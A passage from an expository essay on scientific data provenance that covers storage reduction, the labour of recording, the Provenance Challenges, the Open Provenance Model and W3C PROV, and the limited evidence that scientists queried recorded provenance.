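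Provenance is harder to record for databases and web servers. They handle many small requests, so they generate provenance much faster and in finer detail than a desktop computer does, according to *Story Book*, a paper on a recorder designed for such systems.

Researchers found several ways to shrink the records. Chapman, Jagadish and Ramanan (2008) developed algorithms that find repeated parts of a history and store each one only once. For the brain atlas, a system that stored a complete history with each of the three finished pictures would store 33 step executions, 11 per picture. Nine of those 11 are the same for every picture, so storing those nine once reduces the total to 15.

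In *Evaluation of a Hybrid Approach for Efficient Provenance Storage*, Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues (2013) combined two compression methods. Dictionary encoding replaces repeated text with short codes. The other method, adapted from compressing maps of links between web pages, uses similarities in the provenance graph's structure, such as many processes reading the same libraries. They found that the combination gave the best balance of size, compression time and query speed among the schemes they compared.

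### Keeping the workflow and recomputing the rest

In *Pipeline-Centric Provenance Model*, Groth, Deelman and colleagues (2010) proposed storing much less. Their model relies on prospective provenance, the workflow's description. If a workflow always gives the same output from the same input, this description shows which steps ran and how they were connected, and rerunning the workflow can recreate any intermediate file.

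A package in this model contains the workflow description with its settings, the input data, and basic information on who made it and when. It also links to a virtual machine image, a copy of a complete software environment that another computer can run, and can link to the inputs if a public archive holds them. To examine an intermediate file, a user finds and reruns the part of the workflow that leads to it.

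The team tested the idea on Montage, a program that combines telescope images into a mosaic of the sky. A conventional record of the largest mosaic, which covered a square of eight degrees, kept the following:

| Stored item | Size |
|---|---|
| input images | 4.4 GB |
| intermediate files | 38.0 GB |
| finished mosaic | 13.2 GB |
| virtual machine image | 0.76 GB |
| logs and files for submitting the jobs | 0.16 GB |
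| program code | 0.05 GB |
| workflow description | 0.014 GB |

Groth and colleagues reported that their packages used about 70% less storage on average, and almost 90% less with compression, although they acknowledged that users could compress a conventional record too. Most of the saving came from the intermediate files, which make up two thirds of the total in the table. In this astronomy workload, the logs and workflow description, which record what happened, account for about 0.3% of the total.

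Rerunning the largest mosaic on a rented Amazon machine took just over two hours and cost $2.40. Groth and colleagues assumed that people would rarely inspect or query the records and so would rarely have to pay for a rerun. They suggested keeping full records for data that proved popular.

The model requires a workflow that is deterministic, runs without human intervention, needs no special hardware, and has components that fit together in one place. Many Taverna workflows would not meet these conditions because they called web services on other people's computers, and the user could not copy those services into a package.

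A rerun also shows what the workflow does now, which may differ from what it did the first time. In the Challenge's full-disk case, a rerun on a machine with enough space would produce a good atlas and no sign of the original failure. Groth and colleagues claimed that their model could reproduce almost all errors except those related to hardware. A rerun may be enough for a scientist trying to reproduce a published mosaic, but an auditor who wants to know what happened on a particular day would still need a retrospective record.

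### Human work

PASS required the least effort from its users while they worked, because they could run their usual programs unchanged. But they had to use a particular modified version of Linux and keep their files on a special volume. A file could lose its history when copied to an ordinary system. The Harvard team acknowledged that tying users to one operating system was not a long-term solution, and planned a version that would work over a network.

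To use a workflow system, scientists or support staff had to turn existing programs into workflow steps. Some of the recording was then automatic. Simmhan and colleagues generated most of the wrappers that turned forecasting programs into web services, and these wrappers reported to Karma without further work. The people who supplied the programs still had to add code by hand to report which data each program read and wrote. Kepler normally recorded data passing between actors automatically, but an actor that sent data to another machine needed extra code to register the item and pass its identifier along.

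The work of connecting applications to the second version of PASS varied considerably for the Harvard team. Kepler was easy at first because the team could translate its existing events, but those events did not cover reading and writing files, so the team had to change the parts of Kepler that handled them. For a web browser, the team chose links, a text-based program, over more popular browsers because its code was the simplest. In Firefox, one part of the program handled page visits and a completely separate part wrote files, so connecting a download to the page it came from required substantial re-engineering.

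The team's Python wrappers recorded function calls but lost track of data that passed through built-in operators. If a script added two measurements with a plus sign, the link between the sum and the measurements could disappear. Fixing this would have required changing the Python interpreter, which the team left for later.

Even a complete list of files and steps may lack what a scientist wants to search for. *MTCProv* gives the example of a simulation that reads its settings from a text file. Provenance systems usually record that the program read the file, but the scientist needs the values inside it. In the paper's protein-modelling case, Swift users could run a script written for that application to extract such details and add them to the database as labels. To find all the runs for a 2010 modelling competition, somebody also had to label them as part of the same campaign.

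Someone has to guess which questions will matter before adding labels like these. The myGrid team knew to add its "twelfth order" label because it already had the Challenge's list of queries, but a biologist setting up an analysis has no such list. PASS avoided the guessing by recording almost everything a process touched, but this shifted some of the work to the person reading the query results, one of which was 5 MB.

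### Could overhead explain why people rarely used provenance?

Added running time is a poor general explanation for why provenance was rarely used. Recording typically added at most a few per cent to long computations such as BLAST, and the storage needed was usually manageable when provenance was recorded at the level of whole files. If running time had been the main obstacle, we would expect heavy use of provenance at least in fields that rely on such long computations. Running time is still a reasonable explanation for workloads like the word count, where a careful user might well turn recording off.

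Whether recording is worthwhile also depends on how often someone uses the record. Suppose one useful answer saves a scientist an hour. The 2006 version of PASS added six seconds to a BLAST run, so it would make up for the added time if one run in 600 led to such an answer. A word count that takes 20 minutes without recording would take 50 with it, and would need a useful answer from every second run. These figures treat computer time and a scientist's time as equally valuable, which makes recording look worse than it is.

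Human labour is a more plausible explanation than added running time, because scientists notice an afternoon spent wrapping a program more than a 2% delay. It could explain why many scientists never adopted a workflow system, and why the records of those who did often lacked useful labels. But it can't fully explain why people left existing records unread. By 2015, Kepler recorded every run by default, so the recording was already done when users decided whether to query it.

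## Could the systems answer the same questions and read each other's records?

Scientists might also have left records unread because they could not rely on the systems' answers, or because a record covered only part of a result's history. The Provenance Challenges of 2006, 2007 and 2009 give some evidence on both points. In each challenge, teams ran the same queries on their own records of the same workflow, and from 2007 they also tried to query other teams' records. These experiments were loosely controlled, because each team interpreted the queries itself and reported its own results.

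### 2006: one workflow and nine queries

Moreau and colleagues wanted the First Provenance Challenge to be informative rather than competitive. Teams could run the brain-atlas workflow, run it with stand-in programs, or simulate it. They posted their records and answers on a shared website and filled in a grid, marking each query as one their system could answer, one it could not answer yet, or one they considered irrelevant to their project. When the organisers planned the next Provenance Challenge, they conceded that they had specified the expected results only weakly, so groups had interpreted the queries differently.

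Three systems returned different answers to the query for everything that led to Atlas X Graphic, which looks like the clearest of the nine queries. The Challenge's diagram shows 11 steps, but Taverna returned 23 firings, PASS returned 5 MB of text, and VisTrails returned the upstream part of the workflow. All three teams could say their system had answered the query.

Another query retrieves every averaged image whose warped inputs had gone through align_warp with the setting "-m 12". A system can find the align_warp runs with that setting, follow the links forwards through reslice to softmean, and return the averaged image. If a scientist had aligned three scans with "-m 12" and the fourth with another setting, the answer would depend on how the query was read. The main wording suggests that all four inputs must qualify, while the organisers' explanation requires only that some align_warp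 run with that setting came before softmean. In the recorded runs, all four scans had the same setting, so both readings gave the same answer.

The third kind of query compares two runs. In the second run, the user replaces each convert step with two programs, pgmtoppm and pnmtojpeg, which raises the number of steps from 15 to 18. The other 12 steps are unchanged. The organisers let each team choose the level of detail. A system could report only that the final stage differs, or it could list three removed steps, six new ones and three new intermediate files.

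Moreau and colleagues judged the Challenge "highly successful", based on the turnout of 16 or 17 teams, the quality of their entries and the discussions at the workshop. They reported that most teams could tackle all nine queries, but that it was unclear whether the teams' answers were the same or equivalent. They also found some queries ambiguous and noted that researchers lacked a common terminology.

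This is good evidence that the systems could produce some answer to a wide range of questions, but much weaker evidence that a scientist who switched systems would get the same answer. The entries also differed in how they identified data items, which would matter more in 2007. Some systems gave every item a unique name when they recorded it, while others left users to find the right item with a query.

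### 2007: joining records from different systems

For the Second Provenance Challenge, the organisers kept the brain-atlas workflow and made the wording of the queries more precise. The query that stops at the averaging step, softmean, now explicitly excluded that step's inputs and processing, so its answer contains two steps, slicer and convert, and four data items. The query comparing two runs remained as open-ended as before.

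The organisers cut the workflow into three parts: alignment (align_warp and reslice), averaging (softmean), and slicing and conversion (slicer and convert).

Each team published a separate record of each of the three parts of the analysis. Other teams then downloaded a record of each part, each from a different team, and ran the nine queries as if their own system had recorded everything. To complete the Challenge, a team had to query at least one other team's data. The organisers had considered connecting the workflow systems themselves, with each one running part of the analysis, but decided this would mainly test how well the systems could run workflows together.

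Thirteen teams took part. Some systems mainly recorded the connections between steps, while others recorded dependencies between data items. In the Provenance Challenge summary of the workshop, Simon Miles reported that teams had bridged this difference easily, although the organisers had expected it to cause trouble. A record of steps usually lists their inputs and outputs, so a program can work out how the data items depend on each other. A record of data items usually includes the step that produced each one. Teams rarely needed to contact each other, and when they did, it was mainly about a bug in someone's data. Miles acknowledged that the teams' existing knowledge of the workflow had helped.

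In *Provenance Challenge 2*, Joe Futrelle of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois describes writing programs to translate seven teams' records into a single model. The model had two kinds of node, steps and datasets, and two links, "has input" and "has output". The programs were short, ranging from about 2,500 bytes of code to about 8,900 for Karma.

Matching the names took much longer. Futrelle had to link each team's identifiers by hand to the items in the Challenge's diagram. VisTrails identified items by small integers that had no meaning outside the file containing them, and ES3 identified files by their location on a particular machine. Futrelle could not interpret the records from Karma and another system, MINDSWAP, without already knowing the workflow. He had planned to query all 343 combinations of seven teams' records for the three parts, but he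 ran out of time and completed only the first query.

The records also divided the data differently. The Challenge's diagram has separate images and headers as outputs of the first part, but the SDG team used single data items. The CESNET team did not distinguish headers from images at all. With these differences, even a perfect list of matching names would not pair the records one to one.

The VisTrails team combined its own records with those from myGrid and Southampton. VisTrails' *Second provenance challenge* explains that the team joined the parts by hand because the systems had no common identifiers. For example, the team's queries for Atlas X Graphic started from a long identifier that included the name of the convert step's output port for myGrid, the file name "atlas-x.gif" for VisTrails, and a web address ending in the same file name for Southampton. A program that compares identifiers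 would treat these as three different things, although a person can easily see that they refer to one picture.

### A broken lineage and its repair

Suppose Team A recorded the first part of the workflow, Team B the second and Team C the third. Their combined record might include these links:

| Team | Link |
|---|---|
| A | reslice produced "/data/run5/resliced1.img" |
| B | softmean used "item-0417" |
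| B | softmean produced "item-0425" |
| C | slicer used "atlas.img" |

Team B's item-0417 is Team A's first aligned image, and Team C's atlas.img is Team B's item-0425, but the combined record doesn't show either match. A user who asks what led to Atlas X Graphic can trace it back through convert and slicer to the atlas image and its header. The trace stops there because no step in the combined record produced anything called "atlas.img".

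To complete the lineage, somebody has to match ten pairs of names: two for the atlas and its header, and eight for the aligned images and their headers.

| Names matched | Steps found | Data items found |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 4 |
| atlas image and header | 3 | 12 |
| atlas files and all eight aligned files | 11 | 26 |

The incomplete answer also looks complete, because an original input in a provenance graph is an item that no recorded step produced. A user who saw the first answer could reasonably conclude that somebody had started with a finished atlas.

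One fix is to compare the files' contents instead of their names. An MD5 checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same checksum, and different files almost never share one by accident. If the checksum Team A stored for resliced1.img matches the one Team B stored for item-0417, an import program can add a link recording that both names refer to the same data, and the walk can continue into Team A's record. Futrelle used checksums in this way for the files in the ES3 record.

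The Challenge was a favourable test for this method. The organisers supplied ready-made copies of the intermediate files, so teams that used them had identical data. If two teams had run the imaging programs themselves, a single-byte difference between their output files would have produced different checksums. The method also works only if someone kept the file or its checksum, so it could not be used on VisTrails' intermediate data.

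Checksums can produce false matches too. If two runs fail and each leaves an empty atlas file, the files have the same checksum but different histories. The participants discussed other methods, such as matching items by their place in the workflow or asking the user, and suggested that a system could report how likely each match was to be correct. They also proposed avoiding the problem by having the software that creates a data item name it and every later system use that name.

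Some participants suspected that the Challenge had exaggerated the naming problem. If two systems had really run consecutive parts of a workflow, one would have passed the data to the other, and both might have recorded it under the same name. This objection is fair for systems that connect automatically, but not for scans that a colleague sends by email or a file that someone copies from a shared disk and renames. A scientist would most need to combine two records in these cases, because neither record would cover the whole history.

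### The Open Provenance Model

The participants found it easy to translate between models, which encouraged them to write down what the models had in common. A group drafted the Open Provenance Model (OPM) at a meeting in Salt Lake City in August 2007 and released version 1.00 that December, according to the OPM website.

OPM has three kinds of node. Artifacts are data items or other things, processes are step executions, and agents control processes. Braun, Seltzer and colleagues, in *Towards Query Interoperability*, illustrate this with a chef, the agent, who bakes flour, water and eggs into a cake. The baking is the process, and the ingredients and the cake are artifacts. Five kinds of link connect the nodes:

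| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | a process used an artifact |
| wasGeneratedBy | an artifact came from a process |
| wasDerivedFrom | an artifact came from another artifact |
| wasTriggeredBy | a process depended on an earlier process |
| wasControlledBy | an agent controlled a process |

A "role" can label a link, for example to show which of a division's two inputs was the divisor. OPM also lets a graph contain several "accounts", which are different descriptions of the same events.

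About twenty people discussed the first version at a workshop in June 2008. Paul Groth's minutes, the Provenance Challenge's *First OPM Workshop Minutes*, list the changes that went into version 1.01 a month later. The most important change was to a rule for inferring that one artifact came from another. The participants found that the rule could lead to odd conclusions, so version 1.01 replaced it with a weaker rule and a new relation, "may have been derived from". As in Kepler, the links to and from a process do not show which outputs came from which inputs.

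The workshop also clarified what an artifact's identifier means. Many people had been unsure, so the minutes recorded a request for an explicit statement that the identifier only marks a node in the graph and cannot be used to fetch the data. Version 1.01 added a separate place for the data's value or a reference to it. This made OPM clearer but did not solve the naming problem of 2007, because two valid OPM graphs could still contain the same file under different identifiers.

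### 2009: exchanging OPM records

The Third Provenance Challenge tested OPM on a harder workflow. Fourteen teams took part, according to *The third provenance challenge on using the open provenance model for interoperability* (2011). The workflow came from Pan-STARRS, a project to scan the visible sky about once a week and catalogue what its telescope finds. The workflow loads text files of measurements into a database and stops if a check fails. The checks include whether a file exists, whether its columns have the right names, and whether the loaded values are within range.

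The schedule in the Provenance Challenge plan gave teams from 2 March to the start of June 2009 to run the workflow, query their own records, export them as OPM graphs, and import and query other teams' graphs. There were three main questions:

1. Which text files contributed to a given detection, meaning an object in the sky data?
2. Did the workflow check the range of values in a particular table?
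3. Which step executions were strictly necessary for the image table to contain a particular value?

The VisTrails team successfully queried a record from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC). The Provenance Challenge's *VisTrails, University of Utah* page shows the code for querying both teams' records. The same functions could follow links backwards and forwards in either record, because OPM fixed the links' names and directions. But the team had to rewrite the part of each query that found where to start. The loading step was called LoadCSVFileIntoDB in one record and LoadCSVFileIntoTable in the other. In the VisTrails record, this step produced the item that named the table, while in SDSC's record the step used it.

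VisTrails and SDSC got the same answers to the first two questions from SDSC's record. They disagreed on which executions were strictly necessary, and the VisTrails team noted on its page that the results were inconsistent. The table also includes answers from the teams' own records:

| Record | Team that queried it | Steps in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SDSC | SDSC | 13 |
| SDSC | VisTrails | 15 |
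| VisTrails | VisTrails | 8 |
| PASS | PASS | 1 |

The code on the Provenance Challenge's *SDSC* page suggests why the first two answers differ. SDSC started from the description of the text file and traced what had led to it. VisTrails started from the loading step, which probably had other inputs. The two extra steps in its answer are the check on the column names and the step that stops the workflow if that check fails. Both answers are defensible, because the value in the table did not come from the check, but the workflow would not have loaded it if the check had failed.

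The PASS team asked about a value in a different table, looked for the processes that had written it, and found only the loading step. The other three answers list only steps that came before loading, so they have no step in common with the PASS answer. The PASS team explained that its system tracked control decisions only when data also passed between the steps, so the record did not show whether the successful check for a file had been necessary. The team also ran its queries before exporting the record to OPM, so its answers provide little evidence of how well OPM worked.

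The VisTrails answer from its own record includes steps that concatenate text and pass inputs into a sub-workflow. Other teams didn't need those steps because they had built the workflow differently, so the number of steps in an answer depends partly on how the team built its workflow.

The question about detections was also hard to answer, because the workflow passed a whole text file to the database, which created the individual rows. A workflow recorder therefore could not record where each row came from. SDSC gave the loading step another output that listed the detections. The PASS team used a modified database that tracked individual cells, and could trace one measurement to row 7, column 30 of the text file, counting from zero. Taverna could trace the loaded data only to the whole file. Missier (2009), in *Provenance challenge 3 and Taverna*, explained that a more detailed answer would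 require looking inside the loading step's database call.

### Importing records into Taverna

Taverna had a particular problem with other systems' records, because its queries relied on the workflow definition, which an OPM graph does not include. Missier's solution was to construct the simplest Taverna workflow that could have produced the graph:

1. Turn each process in the OPM graph into a workflow step.
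2. Give the step an output port for each artifact it generated and an input port for each one it used, with the links' roles as the port names.
3. If one process used an artifact that another had generated, connect their ports.
4. Attach the recorded artifacts to the ports, as if Taverna had run this workflow itself.

Missier imported graphs this way from the University of California, Davis, from Southampton and from NCSA. Taverna used the Davis record to answer the question about strictly necessary steps, and Missier showed the answer at the June workshop.

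The import sometimes lost information because it ignored the links that showed which process had triggered another and which agent had been in control. Missier also wrote on the Provenance Challenge's *University of Manchester, School of Computer Science* page that there was no simple way to adapt Taverna's original queries to the imported records, even though they seemed to contain the necessary information. The VisTrails team handled the same difficulty by rewriting its queries for SDSC's data.

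Exporting from Taverna also required improvisation, because OPM had no standard way to record the numbers that Taverna gave to repeated firings of a step. Missier added the number to the process's name and also stored it in an extra property. Another system could import the resulting graph without an error. But unless its developers knew the convention, it would treat the firings as separate processes, and a user could not ask for the second repetition.

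In June 2009 the organisers adopted a more open way of managing OPM, modelled on open-source projects, and this led to version 1.1 in December. *The Open Provenance Model core specification (v1.1)* (Moreau, Clifford and colleagues, 2011) lists six requirements for the model, one more than *The Open Provenance Model (v1.01)* (2008). The new requirement is that several levels of description can coexist. VisTrails' export for the Challenge shows why this is useful, as it contained three accounts of the same run: one treated the whole loop as a single step, the second showed each repetition, and the third also showed the steps inside each repetition. Version 1.01 already had rules for such accounts, so the new requirement mostly gave more prominence to an existing feature.

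### From OPM to W3C PROV

By then, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had an incubator group that collected use cases and requirements for provenance. Its work led to the W3C Provenance Working Group, which several people from the Challenges joined. Moreau co-chaired it, according to his biography on the website of the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The working group published PROV in 2013. Like OPM, PROV describes provenance as a graph that connects things, the activities that used or produced them, and the agents responsible.

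Moreau and Groth explained in *The Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge* that the organisers could not run both activities at once and that the working group was pursuing the same goal with the rigour of a standards body. They therefore cancelled a planned fourth Challenge, ended the series, and declared it a success for setting the agenda for exchanging provenance.

The history of the Challenges supports that verdict. Within about fifteen months of the first Challenge's publication, competing research groups had agreed on enough to draft a common model, which influenced a web standard. Braun and colleagues, who otherwise criticized what OPM could do, praised the Challenges for producing a largely accepted model so quickly with dozens of groups involved.

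But the organisers also recorded limits on what the results show about everyday use. After the 2007 workshop, Miles noted that participants had wondered whether their translation programs would work for any workflow other than the Challenge's, and whether they had rewritten their original queries to suit other teams' data. They did not discuss these questions further. In 2009, at least one team, VisTrails, still had to write separate queries for each record.

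These difficulties mostly affected records that moved between systems. A scientist who worked only in Taverna or VisTrails did not need to match another system's identifiers, and most systems could answer most of the Challenge's queries about their own runs. The difficulty of exchanging records could explain why people rarely traced results across laboratories, but not why they didn't examine their own runs.

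### What a shared format leaves open

Braun and colleagues tested how well OPM worked between two very different systems by trying to import PASS records into PLUS, a provenance system from the MITRE Corporation that relied mainly on programs reporting what they did. Both systems could import and export OPM. They wanted to query PASS records with PLUS's tools, which could answer requests such as "return all Word documents within four steps of a 'string search' process".

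Differences in how the systems identified objects again caused problems. PASS identified a file by a number and a version, and created a new version when the file changed. PLUS gave each object a random identifier and was designed on the assumption that the object would never change. Suppose a program reads a log file and then adds a line to it. PASS would record that the program used one version of the file and produced the next. If an importer merges the versions into one object, the file becomes its own ancestor and the graph contains a loop, which OPM forbids. If the importer keeps both versions, it needs to link them, but OPM had no link that meant exactly "is the next version of".

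The records also differed greatly in granularity. The PASS record that Braun and colleagues imported for the brain-atlas workflow had 5,479 objects, or 42,252 counting every version separately, compared with 45 nodes in the Challenge's diagram. Even a test program that wrote a line of text to one file and copied it to another produced 25 objects. A request for everything "within four steps" means something very different in a graph this detailed, because four steps may not get past the software libraries that a program loaded.

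OPM also let developers record program settings in several ways. During the 2009 Challenge, the PASS team first exported them as part of the process's name, then as separate artifacts. A query written for one version would probably fail on the other, although both came from the same system and used OPM. The order of settings can also matter, since some commands accept both "--ignore-case" and "--case-sensitive" and follow whichever comes last. If an importer lost that order, users could not determine from the record which search had been run.

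Automatic checks did not catch these problems. A file could pass a check against OPM's XML format and still contain a link from an object to itself, which the model does not allow. Braun and colleagues concluded that they could not query the two systems' records together for a workflow they had not seen and understood beforehand.

They proposed further rules for OPM. Every exported object would need a type and a dictionary entry linking its name to the system it came from, and would have to appear in the file before anything that referred to it. Groups of objects, called collections, would connect a detailed record to a coarser one. For example, a collection could show that 1,000 separately recorded lines made up one file.

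PROV standardised the links but did not remove the need for such agreements. Two laboratories can both use PROV correctly and still give the same scan different names, or one can record it as a single object and the other as an image and a header. They can also add their own labels for settings and repetitions. Somebody who knows both records still has to write down how they correspond and update that mapping when either laboratory changes how it records its work.

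## Did anyone query the recorded provenance?

Some people queried the recorded provenance, but few cases are documented. In most of them, the person had helped build the system or was using a feature that read the record automatically. Nobody appears to have counted the queries on a working system, so the evidence of disuse comes mainly from what builders wrote about their users.

The answer also depends on what counts as use. A scientist makes a direct query when their work requires the lineage of a result, such as which scans went into a brain atlas. Indirect use happens through a feature built on the record, such as undo, error tracing, automatic reports or the reuse of stored results. For example, when a neuroscientist changes the last step of the atlas workflow, the system can use the record to fetch the old alignments instead of computing them again, and the neuroscientist may not know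 that the record exists. Provenance researchers also run queries as demonstrations, to show that a system can answer them. All the queries in the Provenance Challenges of 2006, 2007 and 2009 were demonstrations.

In 2006, Bowers and colleagues, who built such systems, similarly distinguished automatic uses of the record by software, such as restarting a failed workflow from a saved point, from uses by scientists, such as explaining an unexpected result. They suggested that the scientists' uses were perhaps more significant.

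### "Write once read never"

Alper (2014), a report from Taverna's own university titled *Re-thinking Workflow Provenance against Data-Oriented Investigation Lifecycle*, told the Taverna developers that provenance had until recently been "write once read never". Carole Goble, a member of the myGrid team since its first Challenge entry, reviewed the report.

The body of the report is less sweeping. It divides a workflow-based study into four stages and estimates how much provenance contributed to each:

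| Stage | Example of a question for the record | Use, according to Alper |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the workflow | In which version did someone add this step? | intensive, in Kepler and VisTrails but not Taverna |
| Running it | Which service made this run fail? | intensive |
| Analysing results | Which results came from runs with a search radius of 100? | sporadic |
| Publishing results | Which database did this dataset originally come from? | almost none |

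Alper supported the "intensive" ratings with published research on workflow systems and examples of what they could do, but gave no counts of users or queries. The ratings therefore reflect the features that builders offered at least as much as how scientists used them. The low ratings for analysis and publishing are more informative, because they come from someone close to the project who had no obvious reason to play down its success. But Alper was also developing methods to summarise provenance records, and a gap between recording and use helped to justify that research.

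Some scientists did put the record of a run in the package of files that accompanied a paper. According to Alper, they treated it like a core dump, the raw memory file that a crashing program leaves behind, and included it in case somebody later needed to audit the exact steps. When a public repository asked where a dataset came from, the scientist or a curator usually wrote the answer by hand.

Scientists also kept provenance in their own ways. Alper found that Taverna users often turned important intermediate results into workflow outputs, so that they would appear alongside the final results. They also put details into file and port names. If a file was called "flares_May2013_radius100", for example, anyone who opened the folder could see its most important settings. These users clearly wanted some lineage information, and they went to some trouble to get it without querying the record.

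Alper's footnote on the Challenges supports treating their queries as demonstrations. Some queries combined lineage with the contents of the data, such as the one about headers with a particular maximum value. Every team answered queries of this sort, but most first added the relevant contents to their records and then wrote the queries by hand. A scientist using the same system would have had to do that preparation too.

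### What builders thought end users needed

In 2010, Groth and colleagues wrote that end users did not need detailed provenance in practice, because their needs were limited to specific tasks such as reproducing an experiment or validating an analysis. They used this claim to support their proposal to store the workflow and recompute the rest, but they did not measure what users needed.

*Metadata and provenance management* (Deelman, Berriman and colleagues, 2010) makes a similar claim with a different emphasis. It points out that the history of a data item could in principle go back to the origin of time, but that users do not need that much. Groth, Deelman and Berriman worked on both texts, so the two statements represent one group's opinion.

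That opinion is about how much detail people need, and it could be true even if people often used a simpler record. The same paper by Groth and colleagues also gives evidence of demand, in three cases based on surveys of people who used the astronomy archives at a Caltech centre for infrared data. In one, a researcher wants to find very faint candidate protostars (stars that are still forming) in images of the Taurus Dark Cloud. The researcher needs to know which algorithms processed them, how well the images were calibrated, how the background was removed, and whether the original files are still available. Groth and colleagues called such details "absolutely crucial" for a meaningful analysis.

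The surveys show that some astronomers had questions about lineage, but not that they would have queried a workflow system for the answers. The paper does not report how many people took part or how often they had such questions. Good documentation could also answer many of these questions, because a description of the standard processing applies to every image that went through it. This fits Alper's observation that scientists consider the workflow description, or prospective provenance, the most important part of a result's history.

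### myExperiment counted workflows

Usage figures do exist for myExperiment, the public website where scientists shared workflows. *Trends in Use of Scientific Workflows* (Littauer, Ram and colleagues, 2012) collected data on workflows posted there since the site opened in 2007. At the time of the study, the site had more than 5,000 registered users, but only 346, fewer than 7%, had uploaded a workflow. Most of them had uploaded only one, while the two most active had uploaded 400 between them.

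Littauer and colleagues estimated how much people used each workflow from its views and downloads, which are rough measures. One workflow had about 10,000 views and 4,000 downloads, which the team attributed to its place at the top of the default list, where beginners would see it first. The team's own data collection also slightly raised the counts. Use fell significantly thirty days after a workflow's upload. More complex workflows and those with several published versions had more downloads, but the amount of documentation made no apparent difference.

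None of these numbers measures the use of retrospective provenance. A download shows that someone took a copy of a workflow, but not whether they ran it, let alone looked at the record of a run. The figures do suggest that people were interested in workflows as methods. *myExperiment 2.0* (Soiland-Reyes, 2012) gives the example of Paul, a researcher who had written a workflow to identify biological pathways behind resistance to a parasitic disease in cattle. Another researcher, Jo, studied whipworm in mice and reran one of Paul's workflows without changing it. She found pathways that might explain why male and female mice differ in their ability to expel the worm, which a two-year manual study had failed to find. Jo used the workflow's steps and didn't need the history of Paul's runs.

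Soiland-Reyes also estimated that about half the workflows on myExperiment did not run correctly. He didn't know whether the services they called had disappeared or some had never worked. A record of a successful run could have helped settle that. But his February 2012 slides still list "provenance analysis and use" among the project's next steps.

### Nobody seems to have published a query log

The best evidence would be a log from a working installation showing who queried the provenance record, when, and about which run. There is no known study of such logs for Taverna, Kepler or VisTrails, although one may exist, and some groups may have kept logs without publishing them.

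Without query logs, the claim that people rarely used provenance is an informed impression. We can't tell a system that nobody queried from one that a small group queried every week. Soiland-Reyes put Taverna downloads at about 85,000. If one download in a hundred belonged to somebody who occasionally traced a result, that would be 850 people, and the developers might never have heard from most of them. We also don't know whether use varied between fields, or whether the people who tried a lineage query found it useful enough to try again.

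Even a complete query log would not be enough to show whether scientists neglected provenance. A biologist whose workflows ran well all year might have had a reason to trace a result only twice, in which case two queries would be full use of the record. The log would also miss anyone who found the answer in a file name. Somebody would also have to interview or observe scientists to learn how often they had questions about lineage and how they answered them.

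### The fourth Provenance Challenge

The organisers of the Provenance Challenges recognised that they had not yet shown provenance in use. In March 2010 they began planning the Fourth and Last Provenance Challenge. One reason, Moreau and Groth wrote, was that "there is no point capturing provenance if we do not make use of it". The organisers wanted teams to build something that would have been impossible without provenance. They also wanted to move beyond scientific workflows to situations in which people made decisions, worked on their own desktops and in the cloud, and published or downloaded files on the web.

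In *PC4 Call for Scenario Proposals (Draft)*, Moreau (2010) asked for scenarios that included the intended users and the questions they would ask. The page lists eleven proposals, on subjects including Wikipedia's revision history, audit trails for market transactions, evidence for government policy and reports on national fisheries. The organisers then polled the community, asking each person to choose three.

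About 25 people met on 17 June 2010 to decide on the details of the fourth Provenance Challenge. According to the Challenge's *Notes on PC4 Scoping Workshop*, they identified 14 kinds of activity for it to cover, such as making a decision, citing data in a paper and editing a document together. They also wrote 23 example queries, including "Why didn't my workflow reproduce?", "Did anyone plagiarise my data?" and "Did anybody make money off my data?" These queries were much closer to everyday concerns than the brain-atlas queries of 2006.

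Eight teams expressed interest in computational workflows and eight in publishing data at a web address, but the notes show no team for eight of the 14 activities, including citing data and collaborative editing. The list of interested teams was tentative, so some might have volunteered later. Manchester's draft expression of interest, on another Provenance Challenge page, was conditional on resources, and it had none available at the time.

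The workshop participants disagreed strongly about whether everyone should work on one scenario. Some teams would not have had time to implement an unfamiliar scenario. But if teams could choose, they would probably pick scenarios where exchanging records was easy, or work only with partners they already knew. The participants settled on an abstract chain of activities, with a specified type of data passing from each to the next. Teams could carry out their part in their own field as long as they produced the right type of data, or use a suggested crystallography scenario.

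Miles, Hedges and Fabiane, in *Provenance of Published Crystal Images*, had proposed the crystallography scenario. They noted that it included human decisions and that users would need to determine provenance long after the work was finished. Crystallographers at King's College London had carried out an experiment of this kind, which the Provenance Challenge's *Crystallography Workflow* describes:

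1. The crystallographer fires X-rays at a protein crystal, inspects three images and rejects the crystal.
2. A second crystal gives better images, so the crystallographer collects 360 in total.
3. Software turns the images into measurements, and the crystallographer uses the known structure of a similar protein to work out where the atoms are.
4. The crystallographer corrects the structure in several rounds, then submits it to a public database.
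5. Colleagues write a paper on a wiki, publish it and revise the text after comments on Twitter.

One of the nine provenance questions is how to find the raw images behind a published structure ten years later, when the desktop computer that held the data is gone and nobody remembers the details. Another is why the crystallographer repeated the first part of the experiment. An ordinary workflow log could show that the step ran again, but not the reason, which was that the crystallographer first needed a better crystal and then more images. The page describes the questions as "confirmed as valuable to answer" without naming who confirmed them. This is still better evidence of demand than the 2006 queries, which computer scientists wrote.

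The scenario also included one automated, linear workflow, the part that Taverna or Kepler would have recorded most easily. According to the Provenance Challenge page on the abstract scenario, this part contained nothing of particular interest for provenance. The interesting questions were about human decisions and what happened before and after the automated steps.

The organisers did not get far with the preparations. The timetable ran from July 2010 to a final workshop on 10 June 2011, and teams were due to query real records by the end of March. The abstract scenario was ready in July, but 12 of its 13 expected outputs were still marked with question marks. The crystallography page had firm answers to only three of its nine questions. The organisers made a sample OPM graph by hand. The last edit to the crystallography page in the site's Provenance Challenge change log is dated 10 October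 2010.

The same log dates the page with the closing notice to 9 May 2011, a month before the planned workshop. The Provenance Challenge site's index lists teams for the first three Challenges but none for the fourth, and there is no sign that any team ran the planned queries on recorded data.

Moreau and Groth ended the Challenge to make time for the W3C group, so the cancellation is poor evidence that provenance had no uses. But their notice mentions only the goal of exchanging records between systems and omits the other goal, showing what people could do only with provenance. The community therefore got a standard format without the exercise that would have most directly tested whether provenance was useful.

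### Students returned to earlier versions in VisTrails

In one of the clearest cases of regular use, 30 students in a scientific visualization course used VisTrails for six assignments over four months. With each assignment, they submitted the version tree, VisTrails' record of their edits. Lins, Koop and colleagues analysed the students' work in *Examining Statistics of Workflow Evolution Provenance*.

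A branch in the tree means a student went back to an earlier version and changed it. Some students' assignments had dozens of branches, so going back was a normal part of their work.

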